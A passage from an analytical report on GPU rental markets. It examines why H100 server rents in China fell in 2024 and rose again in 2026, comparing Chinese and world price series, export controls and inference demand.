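The American market is better documented, but regulators still question its prices. The exchange operator CME Group planned to launch futures based on H100 and B200 rents in October 2026, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission extended its review, as 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reports. Many rents are set in private contracts, so the regulator wanted to know whether an index could represent the market and whether a large supplier or customer could manipulate it. The launch has since slipped to 2027.

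Two H100 measures from that October show how large the differences can be. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per GPU-hour for completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds on 16 October. The median advertised on-demand rate for that week was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. The advertised rate was 29% higher:

(3.53 − 2.74) ÷ 2.74 = 29%

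EconoTimes warns that the two are not directly comparable, because they use different data and cover different periods. The gap between them therefore does not cleanly measure the discount that customers negotiate. The transaction measure had risen by 4.6% in 30 days, so anyone who switched from one source to the other and treated them as the same would see a jump six times as large as the real change over a month.

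Advertised rates also vary widely. CF Benchmarks' draft method for an H100 index, *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), treats a provider's average price as suspect only if it is more than 60% from the median. With a median of $3.53, anything from $1.41 to $5.65 would pass. The draft excludes the biggest cloud companies, while SemiAnalysis gives them extra weight in its composite, so the two indices could disagree even if every price in them were correct.

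### How much a 2024 rent can bear

These gaps can be used to test the fall that 36Kr reported, from a midpoint of 150,000 yuan in early 2024 to 75,000 in October. The fall is half, with a margin of about ten percentage points, but that margin allows only for the width of 36Kr's starting range and not for the possibility that the two prices were of different kinds.

If the 150,000 yuan for early 2024 was an asking price, the 75,000 yuan for October was a price customers paid, and asking prices were 29% above paid prices, as in America, then the October asking price would have been about 96,600 yuan. The fall would be 36% rather than 50%. If the first was a paid price and the second an asking price, the same gap would make the fall 61%. Contract length could matter even more. SemiAnalysis's on-demand rents were about 50% above its one-year rents in late 2024. If 36Kr compared an on-demand price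 in early 2024 with a one-year price in October, the October on-demand price would be about 112,500 yuan, and the fall only 25%.

If both errors exaggerated the fall, together they would explain nearly all of it. That is unlikely, partly because contract length may account for some of the American gap, in which case applying both corrections in full would count it twice. World rents under one-year contracts also fell during 2024, which a change in contract length cannot explain. 36Kr's figures are therefore good evidence that Chinese rents fell substantially, perhaps by 25% to 60%.

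Quoted rents are not reliable enough for fine comparisons. 36Kr quoted an October rent for H100s in China that comes to $1.82 per GPU-hour, and Cheah found H100s abroad for just under $2 that month. A difference of less than 10% between two such quotes can't show that H100s were cheaper to rent in China.

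## Why did rents fall in 2024?

H100 rents fell worldwide in 2024, and more than half of the fall in China probably had the same causes as the fall elsewhere. Chips that firms had ordered in the rush of 2023 arrived, and many of those firms stopped training their own models. Chinese rents also began the year unusually high. The ordinary ageing of the chips may account for much of the fall, though the rule that industry insiders use for it has since failed badly. The wait for Nvidia's next chips probably mattered less, and DeepSeek's R1 came out too late to contribute.

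### How much of the fall was Chinese?

In Cheah's history of the world market, the H100 arrived in March 2023 and rented for about $4.70 per GPU-hour. The price rose above $8 as start-ups hurried to train a model before their next funding round, then fell to about $2.85 by the start of 2024. On these figures, the world rent had fallen nearly two-thirds from its peak before 36Kr's Chinese figures begin.

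The fairest comparison therefore covers only 2024. The table compares the Chinese rents with Cheah's prices and two SemiAnalysis series, all in dollars per GPU-hour. The SemiAnalysis figures are for the first and fourth quarters.

| Measure | Early 2024 | Late 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, monthly server rent | 2.92–4.38 | 1.82 | 38–58% |
| World, Cheah | 2.85 | Under 2.00 | 30% or more |
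| World, SemiAnalysis composite | 5.78 | 3.91 | 32% |
| World, SemiAnalysis one-year contract (midpoint) | 2.80 | 2.00 | 29% |

The composite is much higher because of the weight it gives the big cloud companies, so only its percentage change is useful here. If a Chinese server that rented for 150,000 yuan a month had followed the composite, its rent at the end of the year would have been:

150,000 × (3.91 ÷ 5.78) ≈ 101,500 yuan

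The actual rent fell from 150,000 yuan to 75,000, which leaves about 26,500 yuan of the fall, or 35%, to be explained by causes specific to China. That share would be 14% if the starting rent was 120,000 yuan and 45% if it was 180,000. It could also be zero, because quoted rents are so imprecise that the true fall in China may have been as small as 25%, which is less than the fall worldwide.

If part of the fall was specific to China, it looks like the loss of a premium over world prices. In early 2024, Chinese rents ranged from just above Cheah's $2.85 to more than 50% above it, but by October Chinese and world prices were about the same. Fear of a shortage had probably raised the rents quoted in early 2024, soon after the October 2023 export rule and Winner Technology's price increase. A fall from that level would look steep even if nothing else in the Chinese market had changed.

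The option of renting GPUs abroad also limits how far Chinese rents can stay above the world price. But the world price fell too, so a full explanation has to include why it fell.

### The chips of 2023 arrive

Buyers in 2023 took almost anything they could get. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, a digest of two long Chinese articles from November 2024, cites a planner at a leading technology company who said in August 2023 that the company had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices and had even bought up small lots from minor distributors. Sun (2024), in *Shifting Dynamics in AI Computing Power*, reports that resellers who had demanded a 30% deposit in 2023 were advertising servers for immediate purchase in 2024.

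KrASIA reports that hoarded H100s often reached China through Hong Kong and Singapore, and that demand for pre-training had weakened by the time they arrived. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Cheah describes a similar problem abroad, where start-ups signed three- to five-year leases in 2023 to get priority, waited six months or more for the hardware, and then had little use for it. Because they had already paid for the GPU time, they resold it at whatever price they could get.

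Purchase prices provide a test of this explanation. If rents had fallen simply because servers were cheaper to buy, the two prices should have dropped by similar amounts. Sun puts the black-market price of an H100 server at more than 3 million yuan at its peak and about 2.3 million in November 2024, a fall of around 23%. The payback time of a fully rented server, before running costs, therefore grew:

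at the peak price and the early-2024 rent: 3,000,000 ÷ 150,000 = 20 months

in autumn 2024: 2,300,000 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 31 months

Owners were accepting a much worse return, as one would expect if they had too few customers for their servers. The gap between the fall in rents and the fall in server prices may be even wider, because the peak purchase price probably dates from 2023. If so, server prices fell by less than 23% during 2024.

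It is harder to show that new data centres contributed. Sun counts 791 tenders for AI computing centres in the first half of 2024, up 407% from a year earlier, which implies only about 156 in the first half of 2023. But a tender is only an invitation to bid for work, and much of the capacity tendered that spring was probably not running by October, so it would have depressed rents later, if at all. The number of centres is also uncertain. KrASIA reports that around 13,000 had appeared in two years, while Sun counts just over 250 finished or under construction, so they must be counting different things.

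Most of the new chips were not H100s either. ChinaTalk cites a cautious estimate by the business magazine Caijing that China added 700,000 Nvidia H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips in 2024. The H20 is far slower than the H100 at training, and Huawei's chips need different software. Both would have affected H100 rents mainly by giving large companies another way to run trained models.

KrASIA blames the glut partly on a Chinese habit of building computing centres before finding customers, whereas foreign companies supposedly build to order. But Cheah's account of the foreign market suggests that copycat investment is just as common there.

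However, *Affordable HPC* (Wu, Wang and Kutscher, 2024), which surveyed the Chinese rental market to help university researchers decide whether to rent or buy, found that most vendors had sold out of GPUs. Its price table for A100 servers lists only Google, Amazon and Microsoft, although its table for ordinary servers includes Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The paper came out in August 2024, while rents were falling, but it does not date the survey, which may have taken place in the winter, when the market was tighter. Alternatively, the well-known clouds may have been full while lesser-known centres were cutting their prices. Sun reports that cloud companies had begun negotiating with local governments to rent out the governments' unused machines, which fits the second explanation.

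### Fewer firms train their own models

The most popular statistic about the decline in training, from the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, is that only about 10% of China's registered model developers still train at scale. Sun applies the figure to the 188 generative AI models that the internet regulator had approved by 9 October 2024, and reports that about 10% of them (roughly 19 models) were still in active training, nearly half had shifted to applications, and more than 30% had disclosed no further progress. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, a commentary written after R1's release, instead applies the 10% to 144 companies (roughly 14 companies) and presents it as the current figure.

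ChinaTalk advises treating the figure with caution because the Chinese article it translated gives no source. Even an accurate count can't show a decline without an earlier count to compare it with. Some of the 188 models approved for public use may also have been light adaptations of other companies' models that never needed a large cluster, so the 10% doesn't mean that the other 90% had stopped training.

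Reports on individual companies are more convincing. KrASIA's *Two of China’s AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth* relays a 36Kr report that two of China's six leading AI start-ups, which it doesn't name, had cut their pre-training teams by October 2024. Training still took at least 70% of such companies' computing budgets, investors were reluctant to fund another round, and free models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 had become about as good as the ones the start-ups were selling. 01.AI is also one of the six, and may be one of the two. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that it would continue pre-training but no longer chase the largest models. Longport reports his view that a company should not cling to pre-training if its results are no better than those of the free models.

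A company that gives up pre-training usually still fine-tunes, which means adjusting a finished model with a modest amount of extra data. Cheah estimates that fine-tuning takes at most four servers, and often one, while training even a fairly small model from scratch takes at least 16. By that estimate, a company that switches needs at least 75% fewer servers. He also guesses that fewer than 50 teams in the world still wanted 16 or more H100 servers for pre-training, and that more than 50 clusters of that size were available.

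Start-ups outside China also retreated from training. The American chatbot company Character.AI gave up building its own models in August 2024, and *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes other start-ups doing the same. This helps explain why rents fell everywhere, but not why they may have fallen further in China.

Total training may not have shrunk as much as the number of firms doing it. The largest companies were planning bigger clusters than ever, but they mostly ran their models on their own chips, and rents depend on demand for chips from outside lessors. Wang Wei of ZStack told Sun that many model companies still held capacity they had hoarded, and that some had cut back pre-training and no longer needed to rent much.

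Inference was growing quickly, but from a low base. According to ChinaTalk, Baidu's models processed 250 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and a trillion a day in August. Suppose that one GPU handles 1,000 tokens a second, or 86.4 million a day. The rate is only an assumption, since real speeds vary enormously with the model and the length of the text:

1 trillion ÷ 86.4 million ≈ 11,600 GPUs

Even at a tenth of that speed, Baidu would have needed about 116,000 chips, a small part of the million that Caijing thought China had added that year. Caijing called this a "gap period" between the slowdown in training and the growth of inference. Some engineers expected it to last until mid-2025.

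The RTX 4090's rent is evidence against training as the main explanation. The card is a poor choice for training large models across many servers, yet its rent fell by 38 to 46% over the same ten months, almost as much as the H100's. The 2023 export rule covered both chips, so a fading fear of shortage could explain why their rents fell together. A general surplus of GPUs could also explain it, as could the chips' age, since Nvidia launched both in 2022.

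### Waiting for Blackwell

According to an insider in KrASIA's article, many AI companies were waiting for Nvidia's GB200, a newer Blackwell chip that would do the same work more cheaply, and this had reduced demand for older chips.

This explanation makes more sense for purchase prices than for rents. A company that puts off buying servers for a year still needs computing, and renting is the obvious way to get it. KrASIA itself reports that Chinese AI firms were moving from buying to renting in 2024, which should have supported rents. Waiting for new chips does make customers reluctant to sign long leases on H100s, and it may persuade owners to accept lower rents now to lock in a tenant before the chips arrive. Chinese customers had a further reason not to wait, because without a US licence they could get the new chips only on the black market or by renting abroad.

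The dates do not support this explanation either. Nvidia delayed the chip's launch from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter or early 2025, which should have made H100s more valuable for a while. But *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reported on 3 October that on-demand H100 prices had dropped meaningfully in the past month alone.

Much of the industry had expected Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down considerably, according to SemiAnalysis. After the chips arrived, one-year H100 rents fell by about 13% between the first quarter and October of 2025, compared with 29% during 2024, and then began to rise. These figures use the midpoints of SemiAnalysis's ranges. Fear of Blackwell might still have lowered rents in 2024, since people can act on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

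### The ageing rule

An industry veteran quoted by KrASIA said that the rent for a typical computing chip falls by about 80% over five years, and so the drop in H100 rents was natural. At a steady percentage rate, the rule means that a chip keeps 72.5% of its rental value each year. Over ten months:

0.2^(10 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.765, a fall of 23.5%

A rent of 150,000 yuan would have fallen to about 115,000, a little under half of the way to 75,000. At this rate, it would take nearly 26 months to halve. The rule fits global rents better. It predicts a fall of about 21% over nine months, roughly two-thirds of the drop in SemiAnalysis's composite from the first quarter to the fourth.

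It is less accurate over longer periods. It would have taken the H100's rental price from $4.70 in March 2023 to about $2.82 by October 2024, but the H100 was already renting for under $2 by then. It would also have taken the rent for a Chinese server from 75,000 yuan in October 2024 to about 43,000 by July 2026, but lessors were asking 75,000 to 80,000 that month, according to SMM. Customers pay less than the asking price, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

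Older GPUs become cheaper to rent because newer chips do the same work for less money, not because they wear out fast enough to lose a quarter of their value every year. Ageing and the wait for Blackwell are therefore partly the same explanation, and adding their effects would count some of the fall twice. If customers can't get newer chips, an old one may hold its value for years. SemiAnalysis found customers in early 2026 renewing H100 leases at the rates they had agreed two or three years before.

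### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, too late to have caused the fall in rents between early 2024 and October 2024. The retreat from training that the Economic Observer described that October also came before R1. Sixth Tone nonetheless blames DeepSeek for the slump in China's data centres. It says R1 matched OpenAI's o1 model with far less computing, so the country suddenly needed fewer data centres, and other companies gave up on their own models. The mistake was easy to make after MIT Technology Review reported the October 2024 rent as current in March 2025.

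DeepSeek's earlier models may have helped persuade some Chinese firms to stop training in 2024, but DeepSeek was only one of several developers of free models, alongside Meta and Mistral. It released V2 in May 2024, with a new design that cut the working memory each query needs by about 93%, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). KrASIA lists a later version, V2.5, among the free models that were undercutting companies with their own models.

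R1 may even have pushed rents up. A model that is cheap to run attracts more users, and a free one lets any company with GPUs run it for them. *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models had already tangibly affected H100 and H200 prices, and its subtitle described H100 prices as "soaring". Any rise seems to have been short or limited to part of the market. SemiAnalysis's own composite fell from $3.91 in the last quarter of 2024 to $3.60 in the first quarter of 2025, and by 26 March Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), writing for the same firm, called GPU rental a buyers' market. These are world prices, and the effect in China could have been stronger, but the H20 rents needed to check are missing.

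### A burst bubble or nothing to panic about?

Cheah called the fall a burst bubble and advised investors against buying new H100s. He estimated that installing and maintaining one cost at least $50,000, and assumed that it would be rented out constantly for five years while the rent gradually halved. Under those assumptions, an owner needed a starting rent above $2.85 an hour to beat the stock market and above $1.65 to avoid losing money. The Chinese rent of $1.82 was just above the break-even rent, though Chinese costs may well have been different. Cheah benefits from cheap GPUs because his company runs open models for customers, but his arithmetic is easy to check and his advice was reasonable at the time.

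36Kr's experts saw no cause for panic. They attributed the fall mostly to aging hardware and a maturing industry, and thought lessors could adapt. Some lessors were already renting out a few cards for a few hours instead of whole clusters for a year. One expert thought a lessor could cut the payback period from more than five years to as little as two by selling fine-tuning and other services along with the hardware.

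Both readings are partly right. The calmer one understates how badly owners had misjudged the market, since age alone can't halve rents in ten months, and anyone who bought at the peak on borrowed money had good reason to panic. But "bubble" suggests that the chips were never worth the price, which is hard to maintain given the rents of 2026. Caijing's sources among cloud companies and telecom operators came closest in 2024, when they said China had enough computing power for the short term but not for the long term.

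The evidence rules out R1 as a cause and makes the Blackwell wait unlikely to be the main one, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the arrival of hoarded chips and how much from the decline in training. Both push rents down, and they happened in the same months. They should have had opposite effects on the GPU-hours rented, though. Extra chips would lower prices and lead customers to rent more hours, while a loss of customers would reduce both prices and hours. Litong Electronics' computing revenue rose sharply in 2024 as market rents halved, which may mean that customers rented more hours, but the company was expanding and may have taken business from others. ChinaTalk relays a national estimate of 560 million GPU-hours in use at AI computing centres, but it covers only the first half of 2024, so it can't show whether use was rising or falling.

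## Why did rents rise again in 2026?

GPU rents rose worldwide in 2026, mainly because people began using AI models far more. In China, a server with eight H100s rented for 65,000 yuan a month in June and 96,000 in November. The November rent was higher than the 75,000 yuan of October 2024 but well below the rents of early 2024. Export controls and trade disputes kept the newest chips scarce in China, yet the H100 seems to have stayed slightly cheaper there than abroad. The limits on renting chips in other countries came only in November, too late to explain much of the rise.

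### The rents of 2026

The June and November figures cover Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei and come from 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a summary of brokers' research that does not give lease lengths. The table lists them with other rents from the year. Its dollar prices use the late-April rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar from Pan, Mo and Chen's Reuters report, *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (2026).

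| Date | Eight-GPU server | Yuan per month | Yuan per GPU-hour | Dollars per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | B300, one-year contract | Up to 190,000 | 33.0 | 4.83 | Pan and colleagues |
| June | H100, Beijing region | 65,000 | 11.3 | 1.65 | 中财网 |
| August | H100, Zhejiang, one-year minimum | 76,000 | 13.2 | 1.93 | SMM |
| August | H200 | 140,000 | 24.3 | 3.56 | SMM |
| August | H200, for Chinese customers | Up to 105,000 | 18.2 | 2.67 | 豹变 |
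| November | H100, Beijing region | 96,000 | 16.7 | 2.44 | 中财网 |
| 20 November | SMM composite, in H100 equivalents | 95,200 | 16.5 | 2.42 | Yicai Global |

SMM's composite offers a check on the November rent. For eight cards over a month, it comes to:

16.535 × 8 × 720 ≈ 95,200 yuan

That is within 1% of 96,000. The close match is partly luck, because the composite covers the whole mainland and includes A100s, H20s, Huawei chips and RTX 4090s. The two figures also may not be independent, since the November rent may have come from SMM's own regional prices.

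The June rent is less reliable because it matches the telecom operator's bids in early July rather than the 75,000 to 80,000 yuan that lessors were asking. If the November figure is an asking price, it should be compared with about 77,500 yuan, the middle of that range, which makes the increase 24% rather than 48%. Much of the increase probably came after the summer. The Zhejiang data centre was still asking only 76,000 yuan in early August, although SMM had reported a new high for the H100 in a headline on 24 July, two weeks earlier.

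Even at 96,000 yuan, the rent was 20% below the bottom of 36Kr's range for early 2024 and 36% below its midpoint of 150,000. Measured from that midpoint, H100 servers had regained 28% of what they lost by October 2024:

(96,000 − 75,000) ÷ (150,000 − 75,000) = 28%

The H200 usually rented for 120,000 to 135,000 yuan until a provider quoted 140,000 on 6 August, SMM reported. That quote was 84% higher than the one for the Zhejiang H100 server, although the two chips have the same computing speed in Nvidia's specifications. The H200 has 76% more memory, which matters most for running large models. Two quotes are limited evidence, but they suggest that inference was driving demand at the top of the market. The lessor who told 豹变 that he charged Chinese customers at most 105,000 yuan has sites in Malaysia and Thailand, so some of his H200s may be outside China.

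Chinese customers paid more than the world price to rent a B300. 中财网 put the hourly rent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $4.08 in July, up 48% from February, which implies a February rent of about $2.76. In April, customers in China paid up to $4.83 for a B300. That was more than either figure, though part of the gap reflects the fact that the B300 is at the top of the Blackwell range. After a crackdown on smuggling, a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan, and some companies rented because buying had become too expensive.

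### The rise outside China

World rents turned earlier. The table gives SemiAnalysis's H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Month | Composite | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

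The midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March. The composite, which leans towards the big cloud companies, fell by 1% over the same months. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud providers seldom change their on-demand prices and instead let the number of free GPUs vary. The shortage therefore first appeared as "sold out" signs and did not show in the composite.

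List prices rose later. Nebius, a GPU cloud company, raised its on-demand H100 price by 31%, from $2.95 to $3.85 an hour, according to 中财网's *算力租价飙升 Token运营开启盈利新飞轮* (2026). In September, Nebius announced that it would raise its GPU prices again from 1 October, by about 20% on average, according to 中金在线's *GPU租赁价格再上调！算力供需缺口持续扩大 融资客提前埋伏这8股* (2026).

Old figures circulated as new ones in this upswing too. In July, 中财网 reported that one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.77 to $2.40. Those are the midpoints of SemiAnalysis's ranges for January and April, so the $2.40 price was probably three months old.

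SemiAnalysis attributes the demand largely to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Sales at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, rose from an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion about a quarter later. Image and video generators also used a lot of computing. Open models such as the Chinese GLM and Kimi K2.5 brought in more customers.

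Supply could not keep up, partly because memory chips were getting more expensive. Contract prices for standard server memory were on course to reach about five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres. AI laboratories also renewed their leases on H100s, so few returned to the market. By the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to start up before August or September.

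### A late rise in China

Over two years, Chinese and world rents rose by similar amounts. The Chinese H100 rent rose 34%, from $1.82 per GPU-hour in October 2024 to $2.44 in November 2026. Part of that increase came from a stronger yuan, as the rent rose 28% when measured in yuan. World rents on one-year contracts rose 20%, from $2.00 in late 2024 to $2.40 in April 2026. EconoTimes gives a transaction price of $2.74 for October 2026, which would make the world increase 37%, but that price comes from a different series.

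The timing was different, however. In July, Chinese lessors were asking the equivalent of $1.91 to $2.03, including 13% tax, which is 15 to 21% below April's world contract price. If export controls had made H100s unusually scarce in China, renting them should have cost more there. Chinese quotes are for bare servers, often in small numbers and without a fast network, which could explain some of the discount. China may also have had more unused H100s to absorb before rents could rise.

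By November, the Chinese rent was only 11% below the October transaction price abroad, and the two measures are so different that a gap this small doesn't mean much. The steep rise in Chinese rents in the second half of the year therefore looks at least partly like a delayed version of the rise abroad.

### More users and more tokens

Chinese models processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, over a thousand times as many as in early 2024, according to the Chinese broker Sinolink Securities (2026). This was the growth in inference that Caijing's sources had expected in 2024 to end the "gap period". At the speed assumed earlier for Baidu, 1,000 tokens per second per GPU, the work would occupy:

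140 trillion ÷ 86.4 million ≈ 1.6 million GPUs

That is 140 times the figure for Baidu in August 2024. The comparison is too rough to estimate the number of chips in use, but inference had plainly become a major source of demand.

Several companies reported similar growth. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley note in which MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported using up to six or seven times as many tokens in February and March as in December. Daily use of ByteDance's Doubao model grew more than tenfold in a year, according to 中财网's *AI推理需求爆发 国内算力租赁高增长红利来临* (2026). Chinese models' share of world token use also "nearly" tripled, from 5% to 32%, according to the Reuters report. That is more than a sixfold increase, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

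The popularity of Chinese models abroad is weaker evidence of demand for GPUs in China. At the conference Yicai Global covered, a CAICT official said Chinese models had handled 119.1 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and had been ahead of American ones for 29 weeks. But the weights of many Chinese models are free to download, so servers outside China can run them too.

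Model companies could also afford to pay more for GPUs. Zhipu raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter and still had more demand than it could serve, according to Sinolink Securities. SMM's token price index, which stood at 13.495 yuan per million tokens on 20 November, allows a rough calculation of what a GPU could earn:

tokens needed to cover an hour's rent: 16.535 ÷ 13.495 ≈ 1.23 million, or 340 a second

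revenue at 1,000 tokens a second: 3.6 × 13.495 ≈ 48.6 yuan an hour

In this example, a busy GPU earns nearly three times its rent. A company with enough paying users to keep its GPUs busy would keep renting even at much higher prices, while one with few users would lose money at the current rent.

Token use may have grown more slowly after the spring. 中财网's December summary puts it at 175 trillion tokens a day, only 25% more than in March. The summary does not date the figure, which could be several months old. If the figure is recent, either demand had weakened or companies could not get enough GPUs to serve more users. Rising rents fit the second explanation better.

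### Demand up 417%, supply up 128%

The most widely repeated evidence of a Chinese shortage is two growth rates from CAICT. In the first quarter of 2026, domestic demand for AI computing was 417% higher than a year earlier, while "effective supply" grew 128%. 中财网's *推理算力缺口暴增 算力租赁价格狂飙产业链全受益* (2026), a summary of a broker's note, included both figures on 2 August. The broker Kaiyuan Securities (2026) used them on 25 August, and 豹变 repeated them on 31 August without the word "effective". By December, 中财网 was presenting them as current, without naming CAICT or the quarter.

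None of these accounts defines demand or effective supply. The missing definitions matter, because growth rates alone cannot show a shortage. Demand had multiplied by 5.17 and supply by 2.28, so demand had grown 2.27 times as much:

5.17 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 2.27

The growth figures cited as proof of scarcity in 2026 are equally consistent with a market that had a large glut in 2025 and then reached balance. If supply and demand were equal in early 2025, supply covered only 44% of demand a year later. But if demand in early 2025 was 44% of supply, with more than half of capacity idle, the same growth would have brought the market into balance.

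The interpretation depends largely on what CAICT counted as demand. If it counted GPU-hours used, demand cannot exceed supply, and the second case is almost the only possible one. If it counted tokens, part of the growth needed no extra chips, because better software produces more tokens per GPU. If it counted the computing that companies said they wanted, the total may include inflated requests like those for 128-server clusters in July.

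CAICT's market figures add to the doubt, because rental revenue grew by only 62% in the same quarter. If rented capacity had grown as fast as effective supply, the average revenue per unit of computing would have fallen:

1.62 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 0.71, a fall of 29%

Worldwide, rents on one-year H100 contracts were slightly higher than a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that big companies added much of the new capacity for their own use, or that CAICT measured supply in calculations per second, which newer chips provide more cheaply. The forecast that usually accompanies these numbers, a market of more than 260 billion yuan in 2026, is also oddly low for a boom, because four quarters at the first quarter's 68 billion would total 272 billion.

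### The H200s that did not arrive

Chinese companies expected to ease the shortage with H200s, but none had reached China by the end of April, despite the new US licences. Pan and colleagues report that both governments had approved the sales but still disagreed about the conditions, and that the uncertainty pushed buyers towards the B300. Beijing then let H200s in only case by case, and the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

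The two companies' reported US allowances were up to 100,000 chips each, and even a small part of that would have been large for the rental market. A tenth of 100,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers, nearly ten times the 128-server cluster that no single supplier could deliver in July. Rents would therefore probably have been lower without the block. The block affects rents mostly through the big internet companies, which have less need to rent from others when they receive their own H200s.

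The block cannot easily explain why rents rose faster later in the year, though, because it was tightest in the spring. H100 rents also kept rising after the first deliveries, but those deliveries may have been too small to affect rents.

Domestic chips did not bring quick relief either. In August, SMM expected the shortage of high-end computing to ease in the fourth quarter, when telecom operators would begin leasing out clusters of Huawei's new Ascend 950. But H100 rents in the Beijing region reached 96,000 yuan in November. The clusters may have come late, or customers with software written for Nvidia chips may not have wanted them. 豹变's interviewees describe errors and delays when they move complex work to Chinese chips.

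### Limits on renting abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not get Nvidia's best chips at home could legally rent them abroad, including in South-East Asia. This option closed in stages. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia required its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. Three days later, *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (The Business Times, 2026) described Chinese companies trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington acted. One major cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve chips, and smaller laboratories were approaching lessors in South-East Asia.

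The US rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that some sellers of Nvidia chips went further, telling cloud companies they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers.

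SMM's composite reached 16.535 yuan one day after the rule began, so the rule itself can have had almost no effect on that price, though fear of it may have raised the price in the preceding weeks. The rule's main effect should come later, as Chinese customers return to the domestic market and leave more chips abroad for everyone else. That would raise Chinese rents relative to rents abroad.

The second half of that effect has begun. Stan reports that sellers put thousands of B300s on the market after 19 November, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that B300 rents fell by about 7% in a month. But foreign rents had started to weaken before the rule. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites data from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rental deals, showing that B300 rents have fallen 24% since mid-October. SpaceX cut its asking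 price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, and Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s.

Other evidence from the end of the year is mixed. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. On 3 December, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. Start-ups with unwanted H100s did the same in 2024. Yet in the week to 28 November, only the B300's implied rental price fell, by 5.7%, while those of the B200, H100 and H200 rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

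### What the rise means for the talk of glut

The 2024 glut could still have been real even though rents rose in 2026, because a market can go from a surplus of GPUs to a shortage in two years. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies outside China had many more unused GPUs before late 2025 and competed on price to rent them out. Demand then grew faster than anyone could add chips.

The rise in rents refutes the belief that H100s would quickly become almost worthless. By November 2026, an H100 server rented for two and a half times what the 2024 ageing rule would have predicted.

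Owners have done less well than this suggests. Take one who bought an H100 server for 2.3 million yuan in November 2024 and always had a tenant. Rents for most of 2025 are missing, so assume an average of 70,000 yuan for the 20 months to June 2026 and 80,000 for the next five:

20 × 70,000 + 5 × 80,000 = 1.8 million yuan

At 96,000 yuan a month, the owner would recover the remaining 500,000 yuan in a little over five months, for a total of about 30 months, excluding running costs. At a constant 75,000 yuan a month it would have taken 31 months, so for this owner the boom has only made up for the weak months before it. Some investors did better. A lessor told 豹变 that those who bought high-end hardware cheaply in 2024 and 2025 had expected to recover their money in three to five years and now expected to do so in about two. Any owner who had signed a long lease at the bottom of the market would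 have missed most of the increase in rents.

The shortage did not extend to every kind of machine. Few customers wanted Huawei 910B2 servers in 2026, even at 13,500 yuan a month. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that the use of AI computing centres varied widely and identified those built by local governments and state companies as needing improvement. In June 2026, well into the global shortage, the rating agency Dagong Credit still described China as having both temporary shortages and long-term idle capacity. Demand had caught up with the supply of H100s and better chips, but customers who needed those chips had little use for idle servers of another kind in distant provinces.

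## Do low rents mean that the chips stood idle?

H100s probably did not stand idle in large numbers in 2024. Even after rents fell, an H100 server rented for about 16 times the cost of its electricity, and owners with many unused machines would have had good reason to charge far less. Many other chips did go unused, especially in centres that local governments had built too small or filled with chips that few customers wanted. Most of the vacancy figures that commentators quote don't distinguish between types of chip, and some don't count GPUs at all.

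### What the vacancy figures count

The best-known claim is that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. MIT Technology Review published it in March 2025 and credited two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeated it within a week. "Up to" means 80% is the highest estimate, not an average, and "unused" is not defined. It could mean chips that nobody had rented, rented chips that were running few jobs, or servers not yet switched on.

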